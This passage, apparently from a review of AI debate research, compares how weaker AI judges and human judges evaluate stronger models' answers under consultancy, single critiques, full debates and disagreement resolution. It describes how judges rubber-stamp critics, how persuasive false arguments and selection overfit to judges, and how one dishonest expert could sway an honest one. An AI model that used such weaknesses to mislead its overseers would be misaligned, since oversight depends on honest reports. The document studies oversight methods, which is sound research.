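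One of those five gains did not come from the critic. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, a lead of 6.4 points, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's defence lowered this judge's score, and debate only avoided that loss. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate led by 15.5 points. The harm done by the consultant's defence contributed 10.6 points to that lead and the critic's first message contributed 6.8, while the later speeches reduced it by 1.9. Compared with the answer alone, a critique clearly helped in three pairs and probably helped in a fourth.

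The mathematics results also need more caution than the rest. The original study left mathematics out because the scoring covers only the final answer. In one pilot debate, a critic approved a wrong answer after checking the arithmetic but not the proposer's reading of the question. In another, the critic accepted an unproved step that happened to lead to the right number. The scoring would count that as a success, even though the critic had missed a gap in the proof.

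### Accepting fewer wrong answers

In the three original pairs where debate helped, most of its advantage over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that the share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7.3 points for the Qwen pair, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Claude, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed.

These figures are percentages of all verdicts, including those on right answers. Among wrong answers only, the acceptance rate fell from about 61 to 33 per cent for Qwen, 49 to 22 for Gemini and 70 to 47 for Claude. The Gemini figures are less exact because some of its consultancies began from different answers. The critic prevented a large share of these mistakes, but the Claude judge still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

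The picture is more varied when the comparison is with the bare answer. The table gives the number of mistakes in every 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Mistake | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Accepts a wrong answer | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| | Rejects a right answer | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accepts a wrong answer | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| | Rejects a right answer | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
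| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accepts a wrong answer | 16.0 | 27.7 | 19.2 |
| | Rejects a right answer | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The critique helped Qwen by exposing bad programs, but it helped Claude Opus 4.5 mainly by confirming right answers. Claude could solve only 28.8 per cent of the puzzles, and when shown only a completed grid, it rejected about a third of the right ones. With the critic's first message, it rejected almost none of the right grids but accepted slightly more wrong ones. With a consultant's defence instead, it accepted nearly as many right grids, but also many more wrong ones. The critic's agreement was therefore a more reliable sign of a right answer than the proposer's own defence.

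### A critic who is better than the judge

The critique helped some judges and not others, and Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The appendix gives enough data to calculate how often each critic took the right position and how often each judge reached the right verdict from the answer alone. The study states its condition in macro-F1, but accuracy shows the same division.

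| Debater / judge | Debater solves the task | Critic is right about the answer | Judge is right from the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 89.4% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 90.9% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 78.1% | 63.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

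In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge. In the smaller Qwen pair it was only 1.5 points more accurate, and the gpt-oss-120B critic was less accurate than its judge. The Claude and gpt-oss critics were about equally accurate, so the critics' accuracy alone can't explain the different results. Claude's judge was less accurate than the gpt-oss judge, so it had more to gain from a critic's help.

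All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. A critic that always agreed would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so the difference between the first two columns shows how much more accurate the actual critic is. It ranges from 11 to 28 points. The two pairs that gained nothing have the smallest differences, but these are still substantial, at 12 and 11 points.

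This difference doesn't settle the matter because it compares the stronger model only with itself. The judge is also checking an answer, and a model that is weak at solving problems can still be good at checking answers. For example, gpt-oss-20B could solve only 59 per cent of the programming problems but gave the right verdict on 83 per cent of the proposed programs. Although the critic was better at checking than at solving, it could not help this judge.

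Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs also differ in task and model type, since both logic pairs use leading commercial models and all three code pairs use open-weight ones. And the gap would predict the benefit even if judges simply adopted the critic's position every time, because each judge's score would become the critic's and its gain would equal the gap. In the pairs that benefited, judges' scores with a critique were within about 3 points of the critic's, which is equally consistent with carefully confirming good objections and with copying the critic.

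### Checking claims or summarising them

To find out which of these was happening, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify samples of the judges' reasoning. A judge counted as verifying if it did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule from the examples. Restating a debater's claim, or accepting it because both debaters agreed, counted as a shortcut.

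When the three judges that benefited reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking in 78 to 98 per cent of cases with the answer only and in 97 to 100 per cent with a critique. For the other two judges, the rate fell sharply with a critique, from 67 to 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and from 61 to 25 per cent for Qwen3-4B. In a full debate, their rates were 31 and 53 per cent respectively.

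These drops are too large to be sampling noise, although each rate rests on only 51 to 89 transcripts and no person has verified the classifications. Their effect is less clear, because the judges that stopped checking also had critics with no advantage over them, so their results would have been disappointing even if they had kept checking. Separating the two explanations would require a pair in which the critic is much better than the judge but the judge doesn't check, or one in which the judge checks but the critic has no advantage.

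A puzzle judged by Claude Opus 4.5 provides an example of useful checking. In each of five worked examples, a small grid became a 20-by-20 grid with an intricate two-colour pattern. The proposer's output had 165 wrong cells out of 400. It contained copies of the 10-by-10 starting grid in the top left and bottom right corners.

In a consultancy on this puzzle, the judge accepted the consultant's claim that the output consisted of copies and mirror images of the input. It checked the copied rows but not whether the worked examples followed the same rule. In the debate, the critic noted in its first message that the bottom right corner was an exact copy of the input, but that in the worked example of the same size it wasn't. The critic couldn't work out what should be there instead, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge returned to the objection and compared all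 five examples. It concluded that the input appears exactly once in each output, and rejected the grid.

A judge who copied the critic's position would have accepted it. The critic helped by making a specific observation that the judge could compare with the examples, even though the critic had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Elasky and colleagues print two other debates in full, and both are weaker illustrations than the appendix's summaries suggest. One concerns a program that should construct a tree with a given total size, or report that no such tree exists. According to the summary, the critic pointed out that the program's lower limit was too low, but in the transcript it officially called the program correct. Stray working notes in a later speech show that the critic noticed the problem but defended the program anyway, because its instructions didn't allow it to change position.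 The judge, perhaps prompted by those notes, found an input on which the program failed.

The study presents the other debate as an example of a judge ignoring a sound objection, but the full transcript shows that the judge was right to dismiss it. The critic told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that the program gave the wrong output for zero. According to the summary, the program had no special rule for zero and the judge invented one, but the rule is in the full transcript. The program did have a bug, but it handles 0, 1, 2 and 3 correctly, so the bug must affect some larger number. The judge tested the program on 10, but had no official answer to compare with and assumed that the proposer's formula was correct.

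In this debate, the critic's first message contained only its decision to disagree. If other gpt-oss critics were equally brief, it is unsurprising that the judge rarely checked after a single critique, because it had a position but no argument to check. That can't be the whole explanation, since the critics gave reasons in the full debates and the judge still gained nothing.

In all three debates, the judge ruled against the critic's stated position. None of them shows the usual way a critic should help, which is to make a correct objection that the judge confirms.

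### When the critic is wrong

Critics erred far more often by approving wrong answers than by inventing flaws, except in the smaller Qwen pair, where the two errors were nearly equally common. Invented flaws made up 0.8 to 1.7 per cent of critics' decisions on the grid puzzles and 3.0 to 10.7 per cent on code. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because false claims about code are more plausible. A judge can check a false puzzle rule against several worked examples, but a judge who can't run a program may believe a false account of what it does. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the trace.

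In their June post, Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They suggest that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check everything independently. In the original study's account, by contrast, the judges that benefited were the ones that checked. Qwen3.5-35B, which supposedly checked almost every time, had the largest fall.

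The falls in recall are evidence that the judges partly defer to the critic. A judge who always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, but these judges were still right about half the time when the critic was wrong. The questions that mislead a strong critic are also probably harder than average, so a judge working alone would do worse on them too. If the same judge had much higher recall on the same questions when it saw only the answer, the critic's message would be the likely cause of the difference.

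A judge can show its working and still be too easily led. On the grid puzzles, for at least 89 per cent of the wrong answers that judges accepted, they adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it, instead of checking the rule against the examples. Similarly, a judge that adopts a critic's mistaken trace of a program may do a lot of work without questioning whether the trace is correct.

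### Simpler prompts and stronger judges

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told judges to trace an example through the program, to distrust the proposer's defence, to demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and to lean towards acceptance if in doubt. They then removed these four instructions and had the larger Qwen pair's programming transcripts judged again. They also repeated both versions with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, as the judge.

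| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Single critique | Full debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

With a critique, the judge's score is practically the same in every row, so the variation comes from how well the judge does without one. The original prompt therefore made debate look about twice as good as it did with the simpler prompt, because it lowered the smaller judge's scores in the other conditions.

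Elasky and colleagues think the original instructions led the judge to reject correct programs. That can explain only part of the improvement. If the judge had stopped rejecting any correct programs, its answer-only score would have risen from 0.661 to about 0.71, but it reached 0.746. The judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs, perhaps because it was no longer told to give programs the benefit of the doubt. But the simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every condition, partly because it more often returned verdicts in the wrong format, and debate still gave it no advantage.

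This experiment is the best evidence that the gap between critic and judge matters, because it changes the judge but keeps the answers and critiques the same. The critique helps less as the judge gets better at checking answers. Even when critic and judge are the same model, though, the first message still added 4.6 points under the original prompt and 5.7 under the simpler one, both significant. A second attempt at checking can apparently catch mistakes that the first one misses.

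Elasky and colleagues also used the second consultant mentioned earlier to test whether debate's advantage came from its extra computing power. The main text reports differences of +2.1 and −5.6 points as evidence that adding this consultant didn't close the gap with debate. The appendix shows that these are differences between two consultants and one, not between two consultants and debate. For the larger Qwen pair, two consultants brought the score to 0.717, well below the 0.833 for debate, so the conclusion holds. For the smaller pair, debate had no lead over a single consultant.

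This control accounts for the amount of text and computation, but not for the value of a second opinion. Each consultant defended a separate answer, and the judge ruled on each one, so the judge never saw another model's view of the same answer. A more revealing control would give the judge the critic's "agree" or "disagree" with no reasons. If that produced most of the improvement, the critic's verdict would be helping the judge more than its reasons.

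In all eight pairs, the critic and judge also come from the same model family. Such models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would make critiques look more useful than they would be between models from different families. They may also share blind spots, so that the judge misses the critic's errors. In the comments on their post, Elasky and colleagues said they thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and that they planned to test critics from other families.

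Elasky and colleagues recommend running a trial on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding whether to add a critic. A critique is probably worth having if the critic classifies the answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks what the critic says. The trial is easy to run on programming problems with reliable tests. Somebody would first have to establish which answers are right for research plans and experimental designs, which are among the tasks they ultimately want to supervise.

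## What rebuttals and further rounds add

The proposer needs a rebuttal to answer a critic who invents a bug in a correct program, but can also use one to talk the judge out of a sound objection. To find the net effect, Elasky and colleagues had the same judges rule on the same answers twice, once after the critic's first message and once after a full debate with two more rounds of speeches. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairs as of June 2026, with the two one-voice conditions for comparison. The last column is the full debate's score minus the single critique's, in points.

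| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate | Effect of rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +1.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +1.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | −1.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.8 |
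| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −1.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | −1.9 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +1.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −5.0 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four pairs and lowered it in four. All but one of the changes were smaller than 2 points. In the three original pairs where debate helped, the scores with and without rebuttals were statistically indistinguishable, so the whole benefit came from the critic's first message.

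In three rows, the judge did about as well with the answer alone as with anything else. For gpt-oss on maths, the answer alone had the highest score of the four. For the smaller Qwen pair on maths, it tied with the single critique, and for gpt-oss on code, it was within 0.2 points of the full debate.

The proposer's further speeches probably cause the 5-point loss. Consultancy and full debate both include these speeches, and on maths Qwen3-4B lost 8.4 points with consultancy and 5.0 with debate. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from their weaker pairs and found that consultancy led judges into false agreement much more often than debate or the bare answer did.

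### Verdicts that changed

Many verdicts could change and still leave the averages similar if the changes cancel out. For the five original pairs, Elasky and colleagues also counted how many verdicts changed when the rebuttals were added.

| Judge | Verdicts compared | Unchanged | Accept to reject | Reject to accept | Change in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
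| Claude Opus 4.5 | 119 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 93.6% | 39 | 24 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6% | 28 | 104 | −0.2 |

Four of the judges hardly changed their verdicts. Some of the changes they did make may not be due to the rebuttals, since a model can give different verdicts when it reads the same transcript twice.

Qwen3-4B changed 132 verdicts, mostly in the proposer's favour, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. The share of all verdicts that wrongly rejected a right answer fell from 11.4 to 7.5 per cent, as a rebuttal is meant to achieve, while the share that accepted a wrong answer rose from 11.1 to 14.9 per cent. The proposer's replies reversed rejections of right and wrong programs in about equal numbers. Because wrong programs were the minority, their acceptance rate rose more, which made the verdicts less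 useful as a reward. Youden's J, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell from about 0.51 to 0.46.

The format also limited how much rebuttals could help. These critics objected in only 18 to 33 per cent of debates, and in the rest both sides agreed from the start. False objections, which a proposer's rebuttal is meant to answer, were rarer still. With Gemini, there was one in 120 puzzles, so even a perfect rebuttal could not have improved that judge's score much by refuting false objections.

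A longer transcript can also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues looked at programs that the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had accepted after a single critique, in agreement with both debaters, but rejected after the full debate. The judge tended to invent an input that it believed would make the program fail, often making arithmetic mistakes. In one case, it decided that a correct program overwrote the last item in a list whenever an index was −1, although a line in the program prevented this. With the simpler judge prompt described earlier, the full debate's score rose from 0.833 to 0.847, matching the single critique.

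Rebuttals roughly doubled the number of tokens per problem in most pairs. With Claude, a single critique and verdict cost about $0.76 per puzzle and a full debate cost $1.55, not counting the original answer. For Gemini, the figures were $0.13 and $0.49. Someone who wants one verdict on each answer from judges like these should probably leave the rebuttals out.

### Longer debates in other studies

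Earlier experiments give little reason to expect more. The written replies that Parrish and colleagues added in 2022 didn't help human judges. The main comparisons of 2024, by Khan and colleagues and then Kenton and colleagues, used three rounds of simultaneous speeches, so debaters could first reply to each other in the second round. But both studies compared the full debate with consultancy, so they don't show how much of debate's advantage came from the replies. Kenton and colleagues' one-round debates don't show this either, because the team used them to compare stronger and weaker debaters.

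Letting the judge ask questions between rounds also lengthens a debate. Elasky and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy, and dropped the feature. They describe the finding as consistent with Khan and colleagues' results.

In essay marking, however, a second round of debate sharply reduced an AI judge's agreement with the reference marks. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system in which an advocate makes a case for the essay, a sceptic replies, and the judge then gives the marks. *MADRAG* suggests that the second round hurt because longer exchanges become wordy, wander off the point and contradict themselves. No failing input or quotation can settle what mark an essay deserves, so a second round may only give the judge more opinions to reconcile.

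### A tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals

All these studies examine how extra turns affect a verdict. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment examined how extra turns affect the answers a model would learn to give if it were rewarded based on the verdicts. Training a separate model for each format would be expensive and noisy, so the researchers used best-of-N selection as a substitute.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged each branch by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The judge's score for each branch was the probability it gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

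With the whole tree stored, the researchers could apply any amount of selection to the proposer, the critic or the rebuttals without generating new text. Here, best-of-*n* draws its *n* candidates at random from the stored pool, with replacement. If a pool of *N* solutions is ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

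With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the proposer chooses the top one about 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five about 65 per cent of the time. The critic's selection works the same way with the ranking reversed, since its goal is a low judge score. The proposer's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of choosing each correct solution.

A small invented tree shows how the selections fit together. Suppose the proposer has written one correct program and one incorrect one, and the critic has written two critiques of each. The table gives the judge's scores.

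| | No critique | After a vague critique | After a critique with a failing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right program | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 (the failure is invented) |
| Wrong program | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 (the failure is real) |

Without a critic, the judge prefers the wrong program, so best-of-2 picks the right one only if both draws produce it. Selection therefore overfits to the judge, raising the score the judge gives while cutting the proposer's accuracy from 50 to 25 per cent.

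If we add a critic who is equally likely to use either critique, the right program's score averages 0.55 and the wrong program's averages 0.40. This reverses their order, so best-of-2 picks the right program three times out of four.

If the critic also uses best-of-2, it chooses its more damaging critique three times out of four. The scores become 0.50 for the right program and 0.25 for the wrong one. The gap widens, but the order stays the same and the proposer's accuracy is still 75 per cent.

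Rebuttals add another layer, and their effect has to be worked out before the scores are averaged across critiques. Suppose a careful trace of the code shows that the failure claimed against the right program was invented, which brings its score back up to 0.70, while the best reply to the real failure lifts the wrong program only to 0.15. If replies to the vague critiques add 0.05 each, the averages are 0.70 for the right program and 0.45 for the wrong one. The rebuttals have then widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.25, and in a larger pool a wider gap would rank more of the right programs above the wrong ones.

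### What selection did to the answers

Arcadia Alignment ran the main experiment on 28 questions from three sets: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right in 5 to 60 per cent of attempts, so that accuracy had room to rise.

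Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI but led to overfitting on LiveCodeBench. Adding a critic reduced such overfitting on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge accepted fewer of the selected solutions, and more of them were correct.

A rebuttal increased the proposer's accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On Lean it lowered accuracy, even though the judge accepted more of the proofs. The difference may lie in what the judge can check. A proposer can defend a program by tracing it on the critic's input, or a grid by pointing to particular cells, and the judge can see everything it needs to check either defense. Arguments about a Lean proof often depend on whether a named lemma exists in the software library and what exactly it states. A judge that doesn't know the library will find it hard to tell a confident false claim about the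 lemma from a true one.

Making the critic or the rebuttals more persuasive produced no significant improvement. On most questions, a model simply told to attack or defend the answer was enough. But the researchers couldn't conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because heavy selection makes the result depend on a few critiques, so small effects are hard to detect, and because the proposer may not yet have been selected hard enough to need a stronger opponent. On LiveCodeBench, the results with rebuttals weakly suggested that a stronger critic helps, but sampling noise could explain this.

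Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that made the program fail. On one problem where no critic found such an input, choosing the most persuasive critique made the selected answers worse.

One of the printed examples shows that a persuasive calculation can still be wrong. The problem asks how many steps, on average, a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms, each *M* steps long, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which matches the one sample in the problem statement. Two critiques tested it on two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, so it found no error, and the judge's score was 0.59. The stronger one calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, which brought the score down to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk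 takes one step to reach the end of an arm, then four on average to reach the other end. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails on this input, but only by luck, and selecting critiques for persuasiveness doesn't separate such lucky mistakes from correct calculations.

### Is it only more computation?

Each added round also means more text from a strong model, which could improve the result without any argument. Arcadia Alignment tested this by giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest transcript with a critique and rebuttal contained. This made the initial solutions more accurate in all three sets. Debate still produced better answers than the extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but worse ones on Lean.

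On LiveCodeBench, the researchers also let the judge reason before answering and sampled eight verdicts for each transcript. This made the judge more accurate when it saw only the solution, but the stronger model's critique and rebuttal still helped more.

A follow-up comment on the research note divides the benefit of many critiques into the part that comes from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of the same solution and the part that comes from picking the critique that damages the solution most. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal.

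The invented tree shows why averaging can help so much. If the judge read just one randomly chosen critique of each program, the wrong program would win whenever its critique was the vague one, which is half the time. Averaging over both critiques removes that element of chance. The "unoptimised" critic in these experiments averages each solution's score over all 50 critiques, so a developer who generates only one critique per answer shouldn't expect the same benefit.

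The experiment has other limits. It used only 28 questions, though the broad pattern held on 30 more chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. Best-of-N selects answers separately for each question, so it can't reveal a trick that a model would learn on one question and use on others. The researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Critics who could think first might do better and leave less for a rebuttal to add.

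### How rebuttals can improve answers without changing verdicts

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals make almost no difference, while Arcadia Alignment found that they improve answers on two of three tasks. The two findings are compatible, partly because a rebuttal can change the judge's score without changing its yes-or-no verdict, and selection uses the score.

Suppose the judge accepts any program it scores above 0.5. After the critique, it gives a correct program 0.60 and an incorrect one 0.65. After the rebuttals, it gives them 0.75 and 0.55. The judge accepts both programs each time, so its accuracy stays at 50 per cent. But a procedure that keeps the higher-scoring program would choose the incorrect one before the rebuttals and the correct one afterwards.

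Best-of-N selection also favors unusual answers. Elasky and colleagues used one unselected answer per problem. Best-of-N picks the answers the judge rates highest out of 50, and these include the wrong answers the judge is most likely to overrate. A rebuttal could matter for these answers even if it makes little difference to the typical one.

The critics' tasks also differed. Arcadia Alignment's instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked every answer, right or wrong. The proposer therefore had to answer a false objection to every correct solution, whereas critics in the other study rarely made false objections. Rerunning the tree with a critic that is free to agree would show how much of the rebuttal's value comes from undoing the harm done by forced objections.

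The judge's ability may also matter. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped more when they weakened the judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge in Elasky and colleagues' study doesn't fit this pattern, since rebuttals changed many of its verdicts without making them more accurate. A weak judge relies more on what the debaters tell it, which helps only if the proposer's replies are more convincing when the answer is right.

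### Turns that let the experts change their minds

Debaters normally have to keep defending the same answer, which can make later rounds repetitive. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) includes a debate about how to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. One debater gives a complete solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7, in its first speech. The other says that 3 + 3 = 6 is the crucial step but never gets from there to 24. The judge decides correctly after five rounds, but anyone could have checked the solution after the first.

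Jiang and colleagues propose using the later turns to settle the disagreement instead. Two experts answer a question independently. Each then reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, says who has the better argument on each, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads their final positions. The process is meant to narrow the dispute to its crux, the premise or step on which the answer depends.

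They compared this with five-round debate on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, chosen because exactly one of the two experts was right at the start. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last column shows the accuracy of the better expert's initial answers.

| Experts | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
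|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. But debate was a very weak baseline here, given that choosing between the experts' two answers at random would have scored 50 per cent. Double consultancy, in which each expert takes five turns without responding to the other, beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations, so these small judges usually did worse when the experts rebutted each other.

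The gains were greatest for the weakest judges. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger two. They think stronger judges can learn something from seeing two sides argue, which ends once one side concedes.

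This protocol may involve little judging. The experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues tallied. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the experts agree on the right answer. Always trusting the better expert's first answer would have been slightly more accurate on average, at 64.6 per cent, but this requires knowing which expert is better.

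The discussion contributed something beyond deference to the stronger model. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, their protocol averaged about 59 per cent, while debate averaged about 42 per cent.

They also prove that their protocol beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If β is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, both experts end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. The experiments recorded confidence as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so β is at least 0.0625, even for an expert who is always right and always highly confident. The guarantee is then at most 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, so the support for the method comes more from the measured results than from the theorem.

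Other work shows accuracy rising over several rounds when models may revise their answers. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions and chose answers by majority vote, with no judge. Most of the accuracy gain came by the fourth round. Agreement among the models rose over the same rounds and then levelled off.

Agreement can also grow without any gain in accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges who saw one another's verdicts and reconsidered their own. With six judges, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent after one round and to 99.3 per cent after two more. Accuracy barely changed, and every wrong decision became unanimous. In the full panel, asking the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's view produced about 80 per cent of the first-round increase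 in unanimity. Disagreement resolution needs a similar control, in which each expert reconsiders alone and may change its answer. This would show how much of its benefit comes from examining the crux.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that both protocols are similarly vulnerable if they don't. But their own protocol may be more vulnerable than debate when only one expert is dishonest. In a debate, the honest expert keeps objecting to the end, so the judge at least sees the objection. If a dishonest expert can persuade an honest one to concede, the judge sees two experts agree and, on this evidence, will almost always accept their answer.

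## Human judges and AI judges

AI models judged all the recent debates about programs, puzzles and proofs, while people mostly judged debates about stories they couldn't read. The results therefore differ in the task as well as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave people and AI models debates on the same questions, and asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics, such as exoplanets, bioprinting and quantum computers, each a choice between a true statement and a false one. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each gave three speeches of up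 to 100 words. It also played the consultant, who argued for an assigned statement over three rounds and took questions from the judge.

Each debater also had to follow a broader line of argument. The one defending the false statement about supersonic flights had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so its opponent only needed to mention Concorde. Without this rule, a debater defending a false statement could have told a smaller lie, so the rule probably made the debates easier to judge. The consultant had to follow the same rule but had no opponent to bring up Concorde.

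### People who changed their minds

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses, after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. (The groups in their tables add up to 493.) Each person judged one debate or consultancy. Two of the groups below later discussed the question with others, but the answers shown here are from before that discussion.

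| What the judge saw | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main finding is the 16.3-point rise in accuracy in the second row (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, their average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

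The 92 debate judges started 10 points below the consultancy judges and below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of their improvement came from the 45 who began with a false belief about the general topic. Only 20 per cent of these 45 chose the right statement before the debate, compared with 37.5 per cent of the equivalent consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing (*p* ≈ 0.17).

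Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant gain in one group and no gain in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. The groups' final scores are 8.9 points apart, which could easily happen by chance with groups this small (*p* ≈ 0.24). Their changes in accuracy differ by more, 18.8 points (*p* ≈ 0.03 without correction for multiple tests), but that difference depends on the debate group's unusually low starting accuracy.

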